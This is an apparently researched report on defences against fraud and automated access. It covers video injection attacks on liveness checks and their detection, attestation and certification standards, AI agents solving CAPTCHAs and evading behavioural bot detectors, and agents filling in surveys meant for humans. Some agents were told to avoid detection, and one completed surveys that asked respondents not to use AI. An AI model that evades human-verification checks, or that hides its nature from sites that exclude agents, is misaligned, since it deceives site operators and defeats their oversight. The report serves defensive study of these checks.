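Injected videos of real people, in the bottom left cell, may be the most difficult case for liveness detection. They contain no deepfake to detect, and the person was alive when the video was recorded. According to Persona, many of these people were tricked into recording a selfie or took money for it without fully understanding why. In early 2025, criminal marketplaces sold packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12. Asking for a random gesture can expose such a recording. Otherwise the service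 has to detect that the video didn't come from a live camera.

Persona could count only the attempts it caught, and it counted every retry separately. The table leaves out injections that succeeded, so the true share of injections could be much higher than 14%. Of the injections Persona caught, 82% used virtual cameras and the rest used compromised phones, but that split may partly reflect that virtual cameras are easier to spot.

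Growth figures are even harder to interpret. iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, says injection attacks on Apple's iOS grew by 740% in 2025. Without the number of attacks, readers can't tell whether they are common.

### Detecting a virtual camera

The simplest test is to read the camera's name, but attackers can change it. In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at the vendor Verigram couldn't identify the software from the name in 74% of the 2,812 attack sessions they collected. They therefore looked at how a camera behaves when a web page gives it unusual instructions.

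The page requests a series of picture heights and frame rates, some far outside the normal range. For each request, it records the settings the browser reports, the video that arrives and how long the change takes. A physical camera needs time to reconfigure its hardware, whereas a virtual camera makes the change in software. In one pair of example sessions, the real camera took about 60 times as long as the virtual one to switch to a height of 240 pixels. Some virtual cameras also report a change they haven't made. No single clue works across all phones, browsers and cameras, so a machine-learning model combines the clues.

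The team trained and tested its models on the attacks plus 30,000 genuine sessions. All of the models had an AUC above 0.9, which sounds good until an operator has to choose a threshold. The last column below again assumes that 1% of arrivals are attackers:

| Virtual cameras accepted (APCER) | Real cameras rejected (BPCER) | Share of rejections that are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 5.9% |
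| 1% | 68.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 1.1% |

At the strictest setting, a rejected visitor is barely more likely to be an attacker than a visitor picked at random. The 0.1% figure is also very uncertain, because the test set held about 560 attack sessions, a fifth of the total, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one attack. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say that more training data noticeably improved the results, but they don't say by how much. They suggest running the detector at a lenient setting and leaving the remaining attacks to liveness detection.

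The model may also have partly learned to recognise operating systems, since attacks made up 225 of the 234 sessions on Linux but only about 4% of those on Android. For comparison, simply refusing every desktop and laptop would have stopped 57% of the attacks and turned away 9.6% of the genuine users, though attackers would presumably respond by moving to phones and emulators.

Even a perfect virtual-camera detector would show only that the browser was connected to a physical camera. It would miss a compromised phone that replaces the images after a real camera has taken them, and the researchers exclude such attacks from their claims. It would also flag an honest customer who left a virtual camera on after a work meeting.

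### Sensor noise and phone motion

No two image sensors are identical. Some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than their neighbours, and the pattern stays much the same from photo to photo. To a good approximation,

picture = scene × (1 + *K*) + random noise,

where *K* is a small, fixed number for each pixel. Software can estimate *K* by filtering the scene out of several photos and combining what remains, since the random noise tends to cancel out. The result is a fingerprint of the camera.

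Mukherjee and Mohanty (2025), in *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication*, propose that a bank store this fingerprint when a customer registers and compare it with the noise in each later selfie. They measure the match with a score that rises when two noise patterns line up much better in one position than in any other, and they count anything above 50 as the same camera. They tried three cameras, using deepfakes that had fooled a simple blink detector of their own:

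| Source of the tested picture | Laptop | Webcam | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine image from the enrolled camera | 101.6 | 189.2 | 24,550 |
| Deepfake made from a photo taken with that camera | 45.4 | 0.4 | −16,350 |
| Deepfake made from another camera's photo | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | −4,086 |

All six deepfakes failed the check, but the laptop deepfake came within five points of passing. Some of the source photo's noise may have survived in the swapped face. That matters because an attacker might well start from a selfie the victim took with the same phone and posted online. The phone also produced scores thousands below zero. Unrelated noise should score close to zero, so these scores suggest a problem with the processing. The experiment has only one result per cell, so it can't provide an APCER or BPCER.

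Mukherjee and Mohanty argue that an attacker without the camera would find it very hard to put its fingerprint on a fake. But they also explain that the fingerprint can be computed from 20 to 25 images, without physical access to the camera, so an attacker who collected enough of a victim's photos might estimate it too. The bank would also hold data that could link a customer to photos posted anonymously elsewhere.

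The method suits logging in better than opening an account, because a new applicant has no stored fingerprint. Existing customers have to register again after buying a new phone. At account opening, a bank could still check whether supposedly unrelated applicants share a fingerprint, which might expose someone who opens dozens of accounts with one phone.

Motion offers another clue, because a hand-held phone shakes slightly while its owner lines up a selfie. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) recorded 375 genuine captures by 30 seated people using one phone model. The detector that best avoided false rejections turned away no genuine users but accepted 43.8% of simulated attacks. It caught every attack in which the phone lay still. The researchers tested no real injections, and they note that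 a compromised hand-held phone can send genuine motion data alongside false video. A motionless phone is therefore a good reason for a further check, but normal motion is weak evidence that the video is real.

### Attestation by the phone

An attestation is a signed statement by a device, company or authority that something is so. Instead of guessing from a camera's behaviour, a service can ask the phone for a signed statement about its own software:

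1. The service sends the app a fresh random number.
2. A protected part of the phone, or the company behind its operating system, signs a statement that includes this number, the identity of the app and the condition of the operating system.
3. The service checks the signature with a key it already trusts.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. A valid answer is good evidence that the genuine app is running on a real phone with approved software. Strict enforcement would make it much harder to use an emulator, the method that worked against nine of the ten companies in Milan. The check may still fail if an attacker alters the phone without changing the signed answer, or extracts a signing key from a device.

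App attestation doesn't protect video on its way from the camera to the app. Signed capture would protect it by having the camera sign each picture before any other software can alter it. Replacing a picture later would invalidate the signature, even on a compromised phone. Compression and other routine processing would have to happen before signing, or in a way the service can verify.

Few services could insist on attestation in a camera's built-in software today, because many webcams and built-in cameras lack it. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider such attestation technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. They expect customer demand to drive adoption more than regulation will.

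A signed picture can also show a fake. Three of the companies in the Milan study accepted every type of content that the researchers displayed on a screen in front of a phone. Signed capture would have given those pictures valid signatures because a real camera took them, so liveness detection remains necessary however good the attestation is.

### The cost of requiring attestation

Compulsory attestation excludes people whose devices can't provide it, including many desktop users, owners of older phones, and people who have replaced the manufacturer's operating system, sometimes for security. In the data Kurmankhojayev and colleagues collected, 2,873 of the 30,000 genuine sessions came from desktops or laptops. A service with the same mix and 990,000 genuine applicants would have to send about 95,000 of them to another device or kind of check. Attackers can also choose that other check if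 it is weaker.

Compulsory attestation also gives Apple, Google and a few hardware manufacturers partial control over whom the bank admits, because they decide which operating systems qualify and how long an old phone stays approved. A single leaked key could undermine every service that trusts it, and revoking the key could lock out honest owners of the same model. Some anonymous tokens used to vouch for a website's visitors depend on such companies in the same way.

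However, a bank with a mobile app already relies on these companies for the phone's security, and an injection attack is easy to repeat once it works. The fairest arrangement is probably to give customers who can use attestation a shorter procedure, and to offer everyone else a slower check that is just as hard to cheat, such as a visit to a branch. The slower check costs money, and a bank with no branches may find it difficult to provide.

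### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

The European standards body CEN published the first formal specification for testing injection defences, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It is provisional, with an initial life of three years, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Testers first try to find a way to inject data into the product. If they succeed, they send various kinds of false content to see whether the product rejects it.

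Persona (2026) summarises the three evaluation levels. Basic requires no test attacks, only a statement that the product meets minimum technical requirements. Substantial requires testing with at least two injection methods and 10 kinds of content, and High requires three methods and 15 kinds. The ISO/IEC draft, which builds on the European text, allots 25 person-days to a Substantial evaluation and at least 30 to a High one.

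That draft counts a weakness as exploited once testers have made an attack work and then repeated it. Testers don't calculate an APCER, but they do measure how often the product rejects genuine users. The draft gives 15% as an example of a rate too high to pass, which is lenient because it is three times the limit in the US government's liveness tests.

Testers also score the difficulty of each successful attack, adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it required, among other things. An attack with 30 to 39 points counts as Substantial and one with 40 or more as High. If an attack scores above the level of the evaluation, the draft excludes it from the final result. A product can therefore pass at Substantial even if an attack succeeded, as long as the attack was difficult enough.

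An attack's difficulty score can fall quickly. Suppose an attack scores 42, partly because repeating it takes an expert several days, and somebody then packages it into a tool that anyone can use within an hour. On the draft's scales, the time needed to repeat the attack drops from 6 points to 0 and the expertise from 4 to 0, so the total falls to 32. The attack would then be grounds for failing a product under a Substantial certificate, even if it didn't count against that product a year earlier.

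The European specification leaves out masks and screens, attacks at other points on the data path, and the quality of cryptographic mechanisms. The last exclusion matters because the draft requires cryptography to protect the whole channel between the capture device and the biometric system. A laboratory may be unable to inject anything, but it doesn't have to examine how well the vendor protects its keys. A buyer who relies on attestation or signed capture needs a separate security evaluation of that key protection.

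### ISO/IEC 25456 and the NIST requirements

ISO/IEC 25456 is meant to turn the European specification into an international standard with more detailed security testing requirements. Biometric Update reports that experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise, which should make certificates easier to compare. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists the project as a working draft whose comment period has closed. The test laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to Biometric Update's sponsored post *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). BSI's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* describes a separate proposal, ISO/IEC 26655, which would cover testing of deepfake detectors in biometric systems.

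Some European companies need to be tested before the international version is available. Rantahalvari and colleagues explain that ETSI TS 119 461, a European specification for checking the identity of people who use electronic trust services, now requires independent testing against CEN/TS 18099.

Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* notes that in the United States, NIST placed its injection requirement in Section 3.14 of the enrolment volume of SP 800-63-4. At the middle assurance levels, according to iProov (2025), a service that enrols people remotely without a live member of staff must run liveness detection and analyse submitted media for signs of AI generation, and a service that uses faces for login must also assess the integrity of the sensor and its device. NIST doesn't treat AI as a separate type of threat in the guidelines,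 because it reasons that attackers use AI to carry out or scale up threats the guidelines already address. This fits Persona's count, in which three-quarters of the injected selfies contained no AI-generated content.

### A 40-day laboratory test

The strongest published result for an injection defence comes from iProov, the company that sells it. iProov hired Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, an accredited British laboratory, to test its Dynamic Liveness product at a level that Ingenium sets above CEN's High. The plan called for at least three injection methods and 15 kinds of false content. In 40 days of testing, Ingenium couldn't get any injection method to work, and the product rejected 1.3% of genuine users. iProov offers the full report on request.

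The low rejection rate makes the result more impressive. The evaluation supports iProov's claim to have blocked the route, but because the testers had no way to inject a deepfake, it doesn't show whether the product would recognise one that arrived by another route.

Passing a laboratory test does not establish the probability that the next attack will fail. If a laboratory tried three methods chosen at random from all those attackers might use, and all three failed, as many as 63% of methods could still work by the usual 95% standard. Ingenium's testers chose their methods deliberately and spent weeks on them, so their failure is stronger evidence than three random failures would be, but no formula converts it into a success rate for attackers with more time or newer tools. Carta, who edits the European specification and directs a competing test laboratory, tells audiences that no system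 is invulnerable. A bank that buys a certified product would need to know which version the laboratory tested, on which phones and browsers, and how soon the vendor will have it retested after a new injection method appears.

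## Puzzles and behavioural signals on websites

Most websites never check a user's face or identity documents. A forum trying to keep out spam, or a ticket shop trying to stop one buyer from taking every seat, can usually examine only the browser and what its user does on the page. The best-known checkpoint on such sites is the CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart".

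A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people find easy and that a computer can set and mark but can't solve. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and others. They expected CAPTCHAs to give websites a working test until a program could solve the puzzles, and to be useful even then, because researchers would have solved a hard problem in AI. Even a working CAPTCHA answers only the first of the bank's four questions, whether a person is present, and only while they solve the puzzle.

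### From puzzles to scores

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. As software learned to read them, websites began asking visitors to choose pictures, and later to drag a piece into place or click icons in a given order. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) describes a second shift, from puzzles to behavioural detection, which infers whether a visitor is human from typing, pointer movement, scrolling, timing and browser characteristics. In 2018, Google released a version of reCAPTCHA that shows no puzzle and gives the website a score between 0 and 1. The website decides how to respond to a poor score, for example by refusing the visitor or showing a puzzle.

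With silent scoring, most people don't have to solve puzzles, but visitors may not know they were tested, let alone why they failed.

### How well agents solve the puzzles

In May 2025, puzzles still separated people from agents fairly well. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 225 puzzles of 20 types, excluding distorted text and simple picture sorting because ordinary software could already handle those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%, and one using the older GPT-4o solved 5.7%.

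A year later, the gap had narrowed a great deal. In June 2026, Song and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0% on a clean page. The puzzles differ from those of 2025, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, clearly no longer works, since four of the eight models transcribed it without error and a fifth model got nearly 98% right.

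The researchers then made the task harder in three ways. They surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading content, they made five of the puzzle types more difficult, and for eight types they also checked how the agent had reached its answer:

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Path also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
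| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the clicks, drags and intermediate steps were consistent with someone working through the puzzle. Without this check, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88.0% of puzzles of the same eight types. It was therefore finding most of the answers, but the checker rejected how it reached them.

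Most websites let a visitor try again after failing, which makes these results less reassuring than they look. With the path check, the hardest puzzle type was clicking icons in order, which the best model passed 20.25% of the time. If attempts are independent, an agent with that pass rate gets through about half the time within three tries. Websites would also need to know how often people fail the path check, since someone who drags a slider in an unusual way or uses a trackpad badly might fail it. Song and colleagues report no human pass rate alongside these results.

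Without the path check, failing a puzzle is only weak evidence that a visitor is an agent. If people do as well on these puzzles as they did in 2025, 6.7% of them would fail on a clean page, compared with 10% of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. If 1% of a website's visitors were such agents, only about 1.5% of those who failed would be agents, barely better than picking visitors at random.

The companies behind the three best models have since released newer ones, so today's agents would probably score higher on clean pages. Some weaknesses have lasted. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents tested in October still had difficulty with exact counting, precise geometry and steps in a fixed order.

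### What a website can record

A web page can carry a small script that records what happens in the browser. Together with the connection itself, this gives the website three kinds of evidence:

- Browser characteristics, such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. The combination is often distinctive enough to serve as a "browser fingerprint".
- Behaviour, such as the path of the pointer, the distance and duration of each scroll, the gap between keystrokes and how long each key stays down.
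- Connection details, such as the order in which the browser lists its encryption methods, the headers it sends with each request and the time between requests.

To use this evidence, the website's operator collects visits whose source is known and turns each one into a list of numbers called features. One feature might be the average gap between keystrokes, and another the number of pointer movements per second. A classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which kind of visitor. Many of the studies below use XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts visits by a chain of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the average gap between keystrokes is shorter than 20 milliseconds, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

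Researchers often summarise the result as an F1 score. It combines precision, which is the share of visits labelled "agent" that really came from agents, with recall, which is the share of agent visits that received the label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect. With more than two kinds of visitor, researchers calculate a score for each kind and average them.

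### Seven agents and 56 students

In May 2026, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, published the first controlled comparison of commercial browsing agents with people. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded seven agents on it 1,000 times each. Five were commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, and two were open-source. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same three tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 human sessions. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They also tried training it on two of the tasks and testing it on the third:

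| Features used | F1, familiar tasks | F1, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser characteristics | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The agents did not disguise their behaviour, and it was easy to tell from a student's. Each agent's pointer appeared at the target and clicked, without moving continuously across the page. Three agents pasted their text, and three others typed with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed far more slowly and much less evenly. The agents also scrolled in jumps, either straight to the element they needed or in a series of short bursts.

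Each agent also had its own quirks. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the keyboard shortcut for Windows and Linux. Differences like these let the classifier tell the agents apart.

Detection from behaviour alone, however, became much less reliable on an unfamiliar task, because people and agents scroll and type differently in a forum than in a booking form. Adding browser characteristics restored most of the lost reliability, but this may be partly because the agents ran on a few laboratory computers or on their makers' servers, while every student used a different machine. An agent that runs as an extension in a customer's own browser would show much the same browser characteristics as the customer.

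The test portion also held only about 109 human sessions. The classifier mislabelled none of them, but at the usual 95% confidence level its true error rate could still be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, if 1% of visitors were agents, about three in four flagged visitors would be human, even if the detector caught every agent. The 109 sessions came from at most 56 students, so they carry less information than sessions from 109 different people would.

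The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach full accuracy, or about one minute when it also used browser characteristics. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes, so a ticket shop that relied on behaviour alone might identify an agent only around the time the agent paid.

Wang and colleagues also tested two free controls from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. The controls blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so the controls probably recognised it because it identifies itself. The comparison favours the researchers' own detector, which was trained on hundreds of sessions from each agent, and it leaves out Cloudflare's paid products.

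### Detectors with only two answers

Bot detectors have traditionally classified visitors as either humans or bots. A traditional bot follows a fixed script, whereas an AI agent reads the page and decides what to do next. In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, tested how a detector with only the human and bot categories classifies AI agents.

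They trained four such detectors on people and bots, and then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. The detectors had to call each session human or bot:

| Two-class detector | Agents passed as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer for tables of data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

When the researchers added "agent" as a third class and included agent sessions in the training data, three types of classifier recognised every agent in all 30 runs. The runs differed in the classifier or the random selection of data.

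Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the two-class design itself is at fault, because it has no label for agents. The evidence for this is weaker than the figures make it look. XGBoost caught every agent with only two classes. The three-class detectors also had an advantage besides the extra label, because only they were trained on data from agents. The researchers acknowledge that a two-class detector would label agents as bots if trained to. The better argument for a third class is that a shop using such a detector could not block scripted bots without also blocking its customers' agents.

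The researchers used synthetic bots, drawing 5,000 sets of feature values from statistical distributions based on earlier work. They regard the 30% to 39% range as independent of this choice because the people and the agents were real. That is hard to accept, since the two-class detectors were trained on the synthetic bots. Different bots would have shifted the boundary between the two classes and changed the share of agents that passed.

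Real bots may also be harder to tell from agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared people, agents and running bots, including some bots that posed as people or agents. Of its four classifiers, one labelled 47 bot visits as agents and another labelled 46, while XGBoost labelled seven agent visits as bots. Bots and agents that used the same tools had identical connection fingerprints, and an ordinary Chrome browser also matched several of those fingerprints.

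Another weakness of the Munich data is that the people and the agent did different tasks. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agent filled in forms, logged in and read pages. A classifier might have learned to recognise the task rather than the agent. The researchers checked this by removing typing, scrolling and other features tied to the task, and the classifiers still caught every agent. That makes the explanation much less likely, though comparing people and agents on the same tasks and the same website, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a better test.

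In one of the Munich results, a classifier using a single feature caught 100% of agents, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent, and two-thirds of its labels were wrong. A vendor's claim to catch all agents is therefore not useful unless the vendor also states how many humans it wrongly flags.

### What gives an agent away

The number of pointer-movement events per second and the variation in click duration were enough for the Munich group to detect every agent without mislabelling any person or bot as one. The group had also expected timing to reveal agents, because a language model pauses to process the page and plan, then acts in a quick burst. Removing all four features built to capture this rhythm made no difference to the detection of agents.

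Both signals come from Playwright, a widely used automation program that carries the model's instructions to the browser. A physical mouse produces a constant stream of small movements, and the time a person holds down the button varies from click to click. Playwright sends clicks without these movements or variations. The detector therefore recognises the software, and would presumably react the same way to a conventional script that used it.

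The three-class detectors also caught the agent in all 1,274 sessions in which the researchers made it imitate people, across four increasingly demanding levels of imitation. But every session still used Playwright, and the researchers tested only one model in one set-up. They expect the result to carry over to other automation programs that control Chrome through the same interface, though nobody has measured this yet.

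If agents begin to act through the same channels as an ordinary mouse and keyboard, this signature should disappear, and Choudhary and colleagues think their detector would probably miss such agents. Websites would then have to rely on subtler evidence, such as the shape of a pointer path or the rhythm of typing. People and agents differ only by degree in these behaviours, and better imitation can reduce the difference.

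In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded newer agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that work from screenshots. Unlike the agents Wang and colleagues had studied, these moved the pointer between clicks and typed one character at a time. A classifier using behaviour alone still separated them perfectly from 30 human participants, so a lack of pointer movement is not the only sign of an agent. However, with 30 people, a perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%, and the agents weren't trying to pass as human.

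### Recognising which agent is visiting

A website that admits some agents and refuses others has to tell them apart. Agents can identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, but signing is voluntary, so several groups have tried to recognise agents without their cooperation.

Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on a website with seven short exercises, and compared them with the 30 people and with three conventional crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. They trained separate classifiers on four kinds of evidence:

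| Evidence | Visits correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Encryption settings | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical connections, and neither encryption settings nor headers ever identified Google's correctly. Only their behaviour on the page reliably distinguished the three, and that takes time to observe. After three requests, a classifier using all the evidence had an F1 score of just over 0.6, so a website that had to decide at the first page would make many mistakes.

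The high scores for recognising people from their connections deserve less weight because the researchers had participants use the team's laptop to protect their privacy. The classifier could have scored well by learning to recognise that laptop's connection.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the language model inside an agent. They gave 14 models the same browsing software and had them look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, while a script recorded their actions and timing. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. A classifier trained on the recordings reached an F1 score of 0.96 for the most recognisable model on its best task and 0.45 for the least recognisable on its worst. The most useful signals were how long a model paused and how much its pauses varied. The researchers tried two ways of disguising the models,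 but each worked only until they retrained the classifier on disguised sessions.

The fingerprint depends on both the model and the browsing software. A classifier trained with one browsing program did little better than chance when the same models used another, but training on both restored most of the accuracy. New models were also hard to recognise as new. The AUC for telling unknown models from known ones was above 0.6 for most models, but for one it fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. Since companies release new models every few weeks, a website would have to keep collecting examples.

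Identification can also harm the people who use agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that the owner of a malicious page could work out which model is visiting and then show it text known to manipulate that model. Other visitors, including anyone inspecting the site for fraud, would see a normal page. A bank that recognises Anthropic's agent also cannot tell from that alone which customer sent it or what that customer allowed it to do.

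### Asking the visitor

Online surveys are a modest kind of checkpoint. Researchers pay for the opinions of real people, and a respondent who hands the questions to an AI makes the answers worthless. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, July 2026) reports experiments on ways to detect this, including the simplest method, asking respondents whether they used AI.

In February 2026, researchers told three commercial agents, from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, to fill in a survey about drones and privacy. The 270 runs covered three versions of the survey and several wordings of the request. Google's Gemini declined all 90 of its runs after inferring from the consent form that the survey needed human respondents. Claude completed 35 runs and Perplexity 28. In the version that asked respondents not to use AI, Claude declined all 30 runs. Perplexity completed seven of its 30, but each time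 it chose the option saying that it couldn't guarantee to avoid AI.

The survey also asked whether the respondent had used AI. In 61 of the 63 completed runs, the agent said it had, although twice it named the wrong product. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. On the standard version, Perplexity's completions fell from ten out of ten to two.

The human respondents were less forthcoming. Xu and Malkin had surveyed 250 people the previous summer, before such agents were widely available, and looked for signs that respondents were copying questions into a chatbot and pasting back the answers. On Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, 8% of respondents in the standard survey showed these signs, yet everyone recruited there denied using AI. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the combination of copying, pasting and self-reports suggested that 83.7% had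 used it. The true figures are unknown because the researchers could not check independently. A person was probably at the keyboard in most of these cases, so even a perfect detector of agents would have passed them, and the survey would still have collected a chatbot's answers.

These results suggest that websites should ask, since asking takes almost no effort. But the answers depend on how companies have trained their products, and Xu and Malkin tested only three products, at their default settings. Someone who wants to deceive a website can choose a model that answers differently.

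Blocking paste in the survey stopped Perplexity's agent in all 30 runs but did not stop Claude. It did little to improve answers from people on Mechanical Turk, of whom 29.4% gave useless replies such as "yes" to an open question and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had disabled the survey's script. It also inconveniences honest respondents, including those who prefer to write in another program.

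### People who look like agents

Several of the signals that identify an agent can also come from a person with a disability, or from anyone who uses software to operate a browser:

| Signal | Why it suggests an agent | Who else may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No pointer movement | Many agents click without moving a pointer | Blind people who use a screen reader, and people who navigate by keyboard |
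| Text that appears all at once | Some agents paste or insert whole answers | People who dictate, and anyone with a password manager |
| Scrolling in sudden jumps | Some agents go straight to an element | People who move between headings with a screen reader |
| Very regular timing | Software repeats actions evenly | People who use a switch or other device that sends commands for them |

None of the studies above measured how often its detector flags such people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates represent a narrow part of the population. The Munich group's human data came only from people using a mouse, so its detector was trained without examples of people who don't use one.

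An average error rate can hide a detector's errors on a small group of users. Suppose that 1% of a website's 990,000 human visitors use assistive software and that a detector wrongly flags half of them and nobody else. It would flag 4,950 people, or 0.5% of all human visitors. The vendor could advertise that rate as excellent, even though half the users of assistive software faced an extra check or a refusal. Buyers of behavioural detection should ask for a separate error rate for each group of users who operate a browser differently from most people, just as liveness testers calculate APCER separately for each type of fake.

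What a website does after flagging a visitor matters as much as how often it flags visitors. If it responds with a picture puzzle, a blind visitor who was flagged unfairly now faces a test they can't take. Sound puzzles help some blind visitors, but they exclude people who are also deaf, and software can solve them by transcribing the speech. An emailed link or a call to customer service would be fairer, but the website needs a way to contact the visitor for the first and staff to answer for the second.

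Attempts to hinder agents can also harm human visitors more directly. Kang and colleagues explain that one of their six agents, Microsoft's AutoGen, reads a page mainly through its accessibility tree, the structured description of buttons, headings and form fields that browsers provide for screen readers. A website owner might remove or scramble those descriptions to keep agents out, but this would hardly affect agents that work from screenshots and could make the page unusable for blind visitors.

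For some people, the agent may be the assistive software. Someone who can't use a mouse, or who finds a long form confusing, could ask an agent to book a flight or apply for a benefit. A public service that refuses every agent would also refuse that applicant. Access for these people is a stronger reason than shopping convenience to distinguish agents that act for a known person from those that don't.

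### The privacy cost

Behavioural detection has to record every visitor to find the few who are agents, and the recordings can identify people. Kang and colleagues cite a study in which Crichton and colleagues examined the browsing habits of more than 150,000 internet users over two years. These habits were highly distinctive and changed slowly, so a person lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Combining habits with browser characteristics identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 score of 0.869.

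Wang and colleagues also needed about a minute to recognise an agent with both kinds of evidence. A website that keeps such data for security could therefore use it to recognise a returning visitor who has deleted their cookies or hasn't logged in. A company that supplies detection to thousands of websites could, in principle, follow the same person from one to another. Someone who reads about an illness on one site and applies for insurance on another has good reason to object to being tracked this way.

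Keystroke records are especially sensitive because they can include what a person typed and then deleted. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record typing, clicks and pointer movements, and they advise other researchers to disclose such recording and collect only the data they need. An ordinary website may disclose it only in a line of its privacy policy.

A website can reduce the risk by collecting less. Wang and colleagues calculated 468 features for each session, 418 of them browser characteristics, but two features were enough to find every agent in the Munich data. Neither requires knowing what someone types. A script could calculate both in the browser and send only the totals, which the website could delete after making its decision.

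Detection can rely on so little data only while agents use software that leaves such an obvious trace. If agents begin to move the pointer and type through ordinary channels, detectors will need finer measurements of pointer paths and typing rhythm, which also best distinguish one person from another. Websites that keep relying on behaviour would then have to collect more identifying data from everyone, and detection would probably still be less reliable than before.

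## How far detection can keep up with imitation

Liveness tests and behavioural detectors rely on details that imitations get wrong. As imitations improve, detector developers have to find new details and may eventually run out. Whether they will depends on how fast detectors go out of date and on a mathematical limit to what any detector can learn from a given observation.

### Detectors on unfamiliar fakes

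A detector can score almost perfectly on familiar fakes and fail on new ones. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that internet users had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They tested open-source detectors that had AUCs close to 1 on older academic collections. On the new material, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% fall from near 1 leaves a detector with an AUC of about 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. The video figure may be too high, because the results for the three main video detectors imply an average fall of about 41%. The best of them dropped from 0.96 to 0.63.

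The material was hard to classify partly because it came from new generators and partly because people tended to submit media they couldn't judge themselves. It also covered 52 languages and included clips with background music, which confused the audio detectors. But retraining on 60% of the material raised the best video detector's AUC on the rest to 0.82 and the best audio detector's to 0.92, so outdated training data caused much of the loss.

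A 2026 successor, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues), found a similar collapse in detection performance. The researchers used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, modelled on 271 real clips. They tested nine detectors that their developers had trained on face manipulations from 2019. The AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. Two detectors that analyse changes between frames had scored 0.94 and 0.92 on a 2025 collection, but scored only 0.50 and 0.63 here.

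The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from one of the new generators. Its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although none of the training clips came from Veo. Retraining on a different generator lowered the average score, so adding clips from one new generator may or may not help.

Two months later, a group with some of the same members had largely closed the gap. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reached an AUC of 0.958 on the DF26 clips without training on any of the seven generators. However, DF26 was already public, so the detector's designers knew what kind of fake they had to catch. The result is therefore better evidence that detectors can catch up with new fakes than that they can stay ahead of them.

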